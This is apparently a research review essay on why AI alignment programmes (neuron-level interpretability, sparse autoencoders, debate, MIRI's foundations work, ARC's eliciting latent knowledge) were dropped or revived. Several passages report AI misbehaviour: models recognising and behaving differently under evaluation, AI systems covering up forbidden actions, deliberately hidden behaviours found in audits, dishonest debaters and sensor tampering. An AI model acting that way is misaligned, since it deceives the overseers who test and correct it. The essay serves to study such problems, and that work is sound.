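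The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should assign a higher probability to "like" than to "likes". The team used 300 pairs of singular and plural examples for each kind of sentence to estimate how much each part of the model affects this difference, and kept the most influential parts as the circuit. It then fixed all the other parts at their average activation and checked, on 40 new pairs, whether the model still favored the correct verb. It also fixed the circuit at its average activation instead and checked whether the effect disappeared. A circuit that passes both checks with fewer parts should be easier to study.

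Earlier comparisons treated the numbers in an MLP's output as its neurons, but each of those numbers combines all the neurons in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features until the team also changed how it estimated influence. The usual method moves an activation in small steps from one value to another and averages the effect, which is slow and can be inaccurate in deep models. The team instead used RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations around the input and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result, and the circuits were no longer larger than those made of SAE features.

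The team then traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for this question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name a different state's capital. In most of the 50 questions of this type, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

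These results are strong evidence that the old comparison was unfair to neurons, since the final checks ran on the original model and anyone can repeat them. They are weaker evidence that people can understand a model this way, because the tasks have known answers, researchers had already worked out the steps of the Dallas question in another model, and people chose the 23 neurons by hand. Arora and colleagues also write that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

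### The image network, trained again

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to the network where the argument had started. In his new reading of the car and dog circuit, later neurons never recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, so there is no reason to think that the network stores the car there. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

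Retraining InceptionV1 provides more informative evidence. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Retraining with the original architecture still produces deep layers that are hard to interpret. Both versions have the same number of neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the difference.

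Superposition also predicts that unrelated concepts should share neurons more often in smaller networks, because those networks have fewer neurons. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons of small networks covered broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general where a large one has several for particular kinds of car. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports a similar result from later in the essay, where layers that Cammarata limited to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable.

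This is a good experiment because the rival explanations make different predictions. Its main weakness is that it relies on someone's judgment of what is easy to interpret, and here that person already had a view. The experiment also used a small image classifier, which might not be a good guide to a language model that has to store millions of facts.

### What the neurons of language models do

Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative directions of its activation. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

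On this account, many neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs started with one and gained others related to it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons seemed to do unrelated jobs because of faults in the tools used to study them. In many of the cases that seemed unrelated to the Titanic, a Titanic neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". This wasn't visible because the tool showed only the words that came before.

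Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several unrelated roles. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare role connected with tornadoes.

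AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a language model used the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. The team also switched neurons off and substituted the activations that the language model predicted from the descriptions. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

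Accuracy against random text is the easiest of these tests to pass. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of a thousand, and its description misclassifies 5 per cent of active passages and 5 per cent of inactive ones. Only about 2 per cent of the passages it flags in ordinary text would strongly activate the neuron. The test that substitutes predicted activations is more convincing, because a vague description would not repair much.

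Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. They used the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It estimates the average effect, over many positions in a text, that small changes at one layer have on later layers, which lets researchers express a neuron's contribution in words.

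One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", although it looks like a random mixture if judged only by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of them. Facts were spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally stood for related concepts.

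The old and new figures therefore measure different things.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | How well a rater could explain a neuron, from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI's project, 2023 | Share of neurons that were interpretable, by its most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Share of neuron poles with one main job | Roughly 90% |
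| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Share of sampled cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent reflects newer models, better tools and a broader definition of what counts as one job, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. The "John" neuron shows how much the definition can matter, because the same neuron could count as a failure when researchers ask what activates it and as a success when they ask what it adds. Finding out how much of the rise is real would require applying the 2023 measures to a current model, or the new measures to the 2023 models.

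### Are neurons useful for safety?

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tried to use neurons for practical safety work. An AI agent or a simple search chose neurons that seemed relevant, based on what activates them and what they contribute. The neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model (changing its behaviour by adjusting its internal activity).

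We should expect the weaker result on detection if no single neuron tracks harmfulness. A trained classifier can weigh many internal signals together, and it learns from examples that people have labelled as harmful or not. Single neurons are therefore most useful when there are no labelled examples, such as when looking for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that had been deliberately hidden in models through further training. Such auditing is closer to the original purpose of interpretability than classifying text is.

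They also examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped them see how.

### Can readable neurons explain a whole model?

A model may be hard to understand even if each of its neurons is easy to understand, because it has so many. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the 2.9 per cent from Tigges and colleagues. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

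| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. These counts are compatible with the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because a circuit has to reproduce only one preference, such as "like" over "likes", while the neurons in the table have to preserve the model's whole prediction.

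The small share of neurons that Cammarata doesn't yet understand would also be a large number at this scale. If 2 to 4 per cent of the 187,000 neurons in the largest of these Qwen3 models were equally unclear, that would be about 3,700 to 7,500 neurons on every token. An auditor looking for deception would want to know what they were doing.

inneratom-ai also questions how far the original 7.8 per cent, the share of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept, applies beyond the expert neurons. They had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. If that expert is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12 per cent if all the neurons compete in a single ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run that check on the model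 that Goodfire tested, and notes that its router depends much less on which token it is given.

A small rise in average loss can also hide a large one in rare cases. If all of the 2.9 per cent fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would be almost four times as high as average. The choice of text matters because safety researchers care about rare cases more than most people do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers took up interpretability to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Shone and Dunlap's work on hidden behaviours does part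 of this, because it tests neurons on models made to misbehave.

Several established researchers doubt that the findings change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the reactions of three. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' internal processes are understood by anyone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

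*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition in both would cause too much interference and the stream needs it much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. If this is right, researchers can describe neurons one by one but will still have trouble following how the neurons communicate.

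Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the studies from Transluce and Anthropic, which used different methods, also found neurons more useful than their reputation suggested. These studies support the claim that neurons are a reasonable place to start. The claim that networks are "already clean" is stronger, and the evidence for it comes mostly from Cammarata's own audits.

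### What brought researchers back

Cammarata attributes the old failures to weak tools, the faulty architecture of InceptionV1 and misreadings of the best-known examples. Suppose a researcher initially gives neurons an even chance of being interpretable. If they are not, a study like those of 2023 is certain to give a low score. If they are, a study with good tools gives a low score only 10 per cent of the time, but one with poor tools does so 80 per cent of the time. After a low score, a researcher who trusts the tools should put the probability that neurons are interpretable at 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 0.09. If the researcher then learns that the tools were poor, the probability rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44, even without a new experiment.

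The difficulty argument also explains an old failure by something other than the idea itself. But replacing poor tools removes that obstacle, while a hard problem is still hard when researchers return to it.

The timing fits this explanation. Shone and Dunlap's posts came four months after the J-lens, and Arora and colleagues closed the gap to SAEs with an attribution method that they had helped to develop. They also suggest that newer architectures may favour models in which fewer neurons are active at once. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on individual neurons at a scale that people could not have managed by hand. So much has changed that it is debatable whether researchers returned to the old approach. In Sadler's terms, a new insight about how to read neurons would count as a new idea.

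Disappointment with SAEs did play a part. Arora and colleagues complain that SAEs reproduce a model's activity imperfectly, split or merge concepts in misleading ways and require extra training, and they cite studies in which simpler methods did better. They write that until researchers know more about what the true features look like, it seems "prudent to exhaust the neuron basis first". This is the closest the case comes to Wu's reasoning. Every model already has neurons, whereas each new SAE must be trained, and Wu's searcher also returns to old approaches to put off spending resources on new ones.

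However, Arora and colleagues object that recent work on circuits never properly tested neurons. They don't argue that the problems with SAEs show interpretability to be hard, or that this makes the old failure of neurons more forgivable. If they are right, researchers stopped too early and should have continued however hard the problem was.

Cammarata's conclusion goes against the difficulty argument. In Wu's main example, a searcher drops approach 1 and then learns that the problem is easy. The searcher should lose confidence in approach 1, because a good idea would probably have worked by then, and move on to a new approach. Cammarata could be more optimistic about the problem and still favour the old approach because the good news was about neurons themselves, whereas Wu's searcher learns only from a lack of success.

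Researchers gave these reasons after they had results, and their reasons for starting may have been different. Optimism can't explain why the work began, because the news article describes Cammarata as long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, and the essay says the optimism came after many months of studying neurons. A pessimist might have returned to neurons because everything else was failing too, as the difficulty argument recommends, but Cammarata's essay describes researchers returning to re-examine old evidence with better tools.

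Other teams responded to the same years of slow progress by changing their goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems by December 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic.

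## Why were other alignment programmes dropped, and which came back?

Debate between AI systems is the clearest case of an alignment programme that faded and came back. Researchers returned to it because language models had become good enough to argue and theorists had found better rules for debate, not because failures elsewhere had persuaded them that alignment was hard. In three other programmes that stopped or changed course, people who decided alignment was hard chose a nearer goal or left.

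### Sparse autoencoders and full reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped that SAEs would turn any of a model's internal states into a readable list of concepts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a practical test of SAEs in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples.

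The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. Probes that used SAE features did worse than this standard tool. The team had predicted that they would cope better with unfamiliar requests, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data.

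A reader of the post pointed out that a probe that uses only SAE features has less information than one that uses the activations, because an SAE loses some information when it computes its features from the activations. The SAE probe could outperform the other only by generalising better, which is what the team had hoped for.

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team admits that it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs would be useful. It measured progress by how closely an SAE reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

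Later work suggests this measure was a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though the SAEs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Other practical tests went badly too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on tasks such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, and simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked" several times by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong competing method. They had wanted SAEs to do better, which makes the result more credible. But Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote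 the paper, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

DeepMind's team then gave SAE research a lower priority. It still considered SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. One member explained in the post's comments that the team based the decision on SAEs' failures on several tasks, faults in their features, and how contrived the few successes looked.

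Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test of harmful intent provided little evidence about SAEs, because even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not have produced a better classifier. Marks also argued that when a simple method without interpretability does a job better, people should lower their estimate of how much interpretability is needed, as well as their opinion of SAEs.

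If Marks is right that even good SAEs could easily have failed this test, the failure is weak evidence against them, just as low scores from poor tools were weak evidence against neurons. The team member replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but the wide gap suggested the SAEs had missed the concept.

By December 2025 the team had also given up on completely reverse-engineering a neural network, partly because of the problem's difficulty. A model may spread concepts across layers, and when researchers switch off one part, other parts can compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Modern models also reason at length and use tools, so an explanation of one calculation covers less of what they do. The team could not rule out that the goal was achievable with more time. But according to Wiblin's summary of Nanda's interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation,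 Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

The team also had a better alternative to SAEs. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers there used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did not beat this much simpler method. Nanda (2025) used the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that researchers should choose problems on which they can measure success.

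Urgency also mattered, because the team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years and gave special weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence would arrive in two to five years.

Not everyone blamed the difficulty of the problem. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had long been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability, commented under *A Pragmatic Vision* that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". On that view, the idea was bad from the start. Others attributed the same disappointing results to the tools, the choice of test or the size of the task.

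The team's new working habits differ from what Wu's theorem recommends. Researchers look for good signs within about two weeks and drop a direction that shows none. If one approach to a problem fails, they try another. Wu's searcher would also move on quickly at first, but would extend the time limit as failures mounted and then return to the early attempts. A short, fixed limit makes more sense if two weeks of work gives reliable signs of progress. Wu's searcher never gets such signs before the breakthrough.

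Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change later. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey describes a move from trying to fully understand networks towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's first reasons are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needs to find out why.

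Researchers continued to work on SAEs. In *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, Anthropic fellows Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson presented a new version that averages over a turn of conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that also encodes and reconstructs activations, but does so with two language models. One is trained to describe an activation in words, and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its output. Subhash Kantamneni had also led the sceptical study of 2025, so at least one critic of SAEs moved to a new approach rather than returning to them.

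Researchers did return to the goal of understanding whole networks, by studying single neurons. But Cammarata went back to single neurons because he thought the field had misread the old evidence.

### AI safety via debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. If so, the judge could correctly answer questions too hard to work out alone.

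The motivation for the proposal was mathematical. A judge with limited time can use a single written argument to settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two perfect debaters argue, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class and includes working out who wins many board games. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step, which the judge then checks.

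No AI system in 2018 could hold such a debate in words, so the first experiment used images. A classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. OpenAI then spent about two years on trials in which people acted as the debaters.

These trials uncovered a serious fault, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can present an argument with a hundred plausible steps, knowing that one is wrong but not which one. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step either, and has a 1 per cent chance of guessing it. The dishonest debater wins if the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent finds no flaw, but if the judge rejects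 long arguments, honest debaters lose whenever they need one.

However hard alignment is, this was a reason to think that the original rules were a bad idea, but other rules could still be tried. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reported that Evan Hubinger, then on its staff, had worked out two alternative versions of debate that year. Debate was therefore never fully abandoned, although the 2023 catalogue of alignment research put it in its "Graveyard" under a new name.

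Better language models then made proper experiments possible. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue about a story that the judge could not read. Without help, language model judges were right 48 per cent of the time and human judges 60 per cent. With debate, the figures rose to 76 and 88 per cent.

The judges in that experiment lacked information, whereas people supervising a superhuman system would also lack ability. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Google DeepMind researchers, covered more kinds of task. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text the judge could not, but the results were mixed on tasks without a hidden text.

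Meanwhile, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proposed new rules to address the fault. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second system no longer needs to find the false one. If it suspects that one claim in a hundred is false, it can give each a probability of 99 per cent. If the claims were independent, the probability that all hundred were true would be only 37 per cent, so the conclusion no longer looks safe. The guarantee holds only if the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities, and nobody knows how many important questions meet that condition.

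Researchers returned to debate because the tools had changed and someone had a new insight. The timing also doesn't fit the difficulty argument well. When the debate experiments with language models began, training on human ratings, debate's main rival, was producing very successful products, so researchers had no series of failures elsewhere to learn from.

### MIRI's search for new foundations

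In 2017 MIRI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, began looking for a way to build advanced AI that would be easier to align from the start. Its researchers wanted methods whose workings people could see, instead of training neural networks by gradually adjusting the numbers inside them. They kept most of this work private. MIRI also published mathematical research on agents, such as Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings.

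The new directions were MIRI's largest focus for about three years. MIRI as a whole had nearly 20 research staff by the end of 2019 and spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, so the new directions used only part of those resources.

At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Even after three years and with full access to the project's records, Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the field or a flaw in the theory.

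The stated reason for stopping combined difficulty and time. Soares thought progress was too slow given how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive. A deadline can reverse the effect that difficulty has in Wu's model, as two hypothetical approaches show.

| Approach | Chance of being valid | Breakthrough rate per year, if valid | Success within 10 years | Success within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
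| Old and slow | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| New and fast | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A team with 30 years left should prefer the old approach, but one with 10 years left should prefer the new approach, even though it is only half as likely to be valid. So someone can be right to leave an idea even if they believe that it is good and that it failed because the problem is hard.

MIRI had no such alternative ready, and its leaders were as pessimistic as before about most other alignment proposals. They had become less sure which approach was best, so they considered supporting a more varied set of projects, which is similar to spreading effort in Wu's model. They also considered committing to an entirely new approach.

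A return was also under discussion. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff were trying to rescue the work by finding and correcting mistakes in their approach. MIRI recognised that this would leave less time to search for better plans. The hope rested on carrying out the work better, and nobody argued that failures elsewhere had made the old theory more likely to be right.

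By 2024 MIRI had instead turned from alignment research to policy and informing the public, because it thought the research very unlikely to succeed in time (*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). It still stood by Soares's verdict on the work begun in 2017. A reader who welcomed the change reasoned that if people can't speed up alignment work, they have to slow down the development of AI capabilities. This is Wu's case in which a hard problem makes the outside option more attractive.

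The project's secrecy also makes it unlikely that others will resume the work later, because a new team would have neither the results nor a record of what failed.

### From eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its first major report described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose that a system guards a diamond and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may know what happened, but people watching the camera image will believe that the diamond is safe.

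Labelled examples don't solve this, because people can label only the cases they understand. In those cases, a system that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that predicts what people would believe. Training on these labels therefore can't separate the two systems, which give different answers only when the camera footage misleads people.

ARC looked for a solution by trying to refute its own ideas. One person proposed a training method, and another tried to describe a plausible situation in which it would fail. One such counterexample was enough to reject the method. In early 2022 ARC also invited proposals from outsiders. It received 197 and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, but did not find a full solution.

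This is a rare case where there is a record of why people gave up particular ideas. Many were rejected because they failed in the worst case, a stricter standard than most engineers use. If ARC is right to insist on that standard, failures elsewhere are no reason to return to these ideas, because the counterexamples still hold however hard the problem turns out to be. If the standard is too strict, some rejected ideas might work well enough in practice, and returning to them would then depend on changing the standard.

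ARC kept pursuing the goal. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu turned to heuristic arguments, which give a reasoned estimate where a proof is out of reach. Near one billion, for example, about one number in 21 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one n in 430. Mathematicians start with such an estimate and correct it when they notice a connection, such as n and n + 2 being either both odd or both even.

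ARC hoped to explain a neural network's behaviour in the same way. Researchers would first explain why the camera normally shows the diamond. If the camera later showed the diamond for a different reason, the explanation would no longer fit, which would suggest tampering. ARC presented the new work as its current approach to ELK, so it had replaced its earlier methods with ones it considered better.

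Progress toward practical use has been slow. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models* (2024), an ARC paper, tested ways to estimate how often small language models produce an output too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. The methods closer to ARC's programme, which extrapolate from the models' activations, beat ordinary sampling. But a method that searches for inputs likely to cause the output, then adjusts the estimate to account for the search, did better.

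### Do researchers leave the hard problems?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that who stays and who leaves has distorted the whole field. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) illustrates this with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same time on debate, produces small but tangible results and continues. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily measure whether they matter for human survival, so over time the field fills with people like Bob.

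Researchers can abandon a direction without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly between two directions. In each six-month period, a researcher has an 80 per cent chance of getting visible results in the first direction and a 20 per cent chance in the second, and everyone without results leaves. On average, 40 and 10 researchers remain after six months, and 32 and 2 after a year. The first direction then has 94 per cent of the remaining researchers, although nobody has learned which direction would solve the problem.

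Wentworth adds a psychological cause. People who glimpse the hard part of a problem see no way to begin, so they turn to something easier and justify the switch afterwards. For example, they may assume the difficulty away or hope that future AI systems will deal with it. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD, and to let them form a community separate from the current field.

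Wentworth offers little evidence that the field is this distorted. He takes the claim as given, refers to other posts for the argument, and admits to speculating about other people's thinking. Even if his selection model is correct, the easy work could still be the right work.

Wentworth fears that researchers leave hard questions too soon, but DeepMind's team thinks that many stay too long on unproductive ideas. In *A Pragmatic Vision*, the team also expects open-ended basic science to be more common than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. Wentworth and the team could both be right about different groups of researchers. Data on how long researchers stay with a direction, and what they have produced by the time they leave, would help settle the matter, but nobody seems to have collected them.

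The comments on the same post raised a more basic disagreement, about whether modest progress is enough. Richard Ngo complained that much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment and aims only at small reductions in risk. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from such modest steps, and that many people think they can reduce the risk substantially without a deep theory of intelligence. Bob's results may together reduce the risk substantially if Shah is right, but they may never address the part of the problem that matters if Ngo and Wentworth are.

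The four programmes only partly fit Wentworth's account. MIRI behaved like Alice, including by moving into policy. Unlike Alice, ARC stayed with ELK for years with few results that outsiders could use. It could do so because its founder and funders were willing to wait. DeepMind's team stopped working on SAEs even though the SAEs' scores were steadily improving, which Bob would not have done, but it then moved to problems with faster feedback. Debate was not as easy as Bob's story suggests, since its researchers found and published the obfuscation problem themselves.

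If Wentworth is right, many abandoned directions have had very little serious work, so Wu's rule of putting the least-worked approach first would seem to favour them. But it would also mean that a newcomer's few months of failure are almost no evidence about either the idea or the problem. The reason to return would be that better-prepared people could now work on the problem, which resembles a change of tools.

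### How the stated reasons compare

Most of these decisions had more than one stated reason. The table lists SAEs and full reverse-engineering separately because DeepMind's team dropped them for different reasons.

| Work that stopped or shrank | Bad idea | Hard problem | Changed urgency | Better alternative | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at DeepMind | Partly | Not a main reason | Not a main reason | Yes | Others continued; new methods borrowed the plan |
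| Full reverse-engineering at DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Others resumed it through neurons |
| Debate under its original rules | Yes | No | No | No | It returned with language models and new rules |
| MIRI's directions of 2017 | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | No | MIRI turned to policy |
| ARC's first proposals for ELK | Yes, in the worst case | No | No | Yes | ARC kept the goal and changed its methods |

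In the table, difficulty was a reason for stopping one programme and possibly a reason for stopping another. People explained the two returns, to debate and to neurons, by pointing to a change in the approach, the tools or the interpretation of old evidence, rather than by citing difficulty.

Two returns are far too few to estimate how common the difficulty argument is. They are also an unusual sample, because most teams never explain why they changed direction. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for doing so, remarking that "most people pivot quietly". Someone who returned to an old idea out of general discouragement might cite a new tool instead, because that makes a better opening for a paper. Nobody could have cited Wu's theorem before 2026, although a researcher could have reasoned the same way without it.

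The two organisations that did call the problem hard had options that Wu's searcher lacks, because research groups can change the problem they work on. DeepMind's team could replace full understanding with a goal that required only partial understanding, and MIRI could try to slow AI development. Wu's searcher must solve one fixed problem and can respond to bad news only by dividing effort differently between old and new approaches. In that situation, returning to an old approach makes sense.

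## How can a research lead tell a hard problem from a bad idea?

A research lead can distinguish a hard problem from bad ideas by trying several methods on several tasks, some of them easier than the real problem. Counting failures on one problem can't separate the two explanations. A small, direct test of a dropped method can also change the lead's estimate far more than the failures of other methods do.

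### Why failures on one problem are not enough

Suppose every idea for a problem has failed so far, and a lead is considering two explanations.

| Explanation | Share of ideas that are valid | Chance that a valid idea succeeds in a year | Chance that any one idea fails for one year | Chance that it fails for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse ideas, easier problem | 50% | 40% | 80% | 68% |
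| Better ideas, harder problem | 80% | 25% | 80% | 65% |

Even a hundred ideas that each fail after a year don't help the lead tell whether the problem is hard or the ideas are bad, because those failures are equally likely in either case. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve it.

Longer attempts help only a little. If ten ideas each go two years without success, the odds shift towards worse ideas by a factor of (0.68 ÷ 0.65)^10, or about 1.6, so 20 years of work provides only weak evidence.

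Wu's searcher avoids most of this problem by knowing from the start what share of approaches are valid and how fast a valid one would succeed on an easy or a hard problem. A real research lead has to estimate these as well.

### Trying several methods on several tasks

In a crossed design, researchers try every method on every task. Comparing methods on the same task keeps the difficulty constant, and comparing one method's results across tasks keeps the quality of the idea constant.

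The standard model for such data is item response theory, which came from the testing of people. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes its simplest form, the Rasch model. Each method has an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, both on the same scale, and

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A method therefore succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals the method's ability. The invented example below has three methods, two easier tasks, and a target task, which is the one the lead cares about.

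| Method | Easy task (b = 0) | Medium task (b = 1) | Target (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
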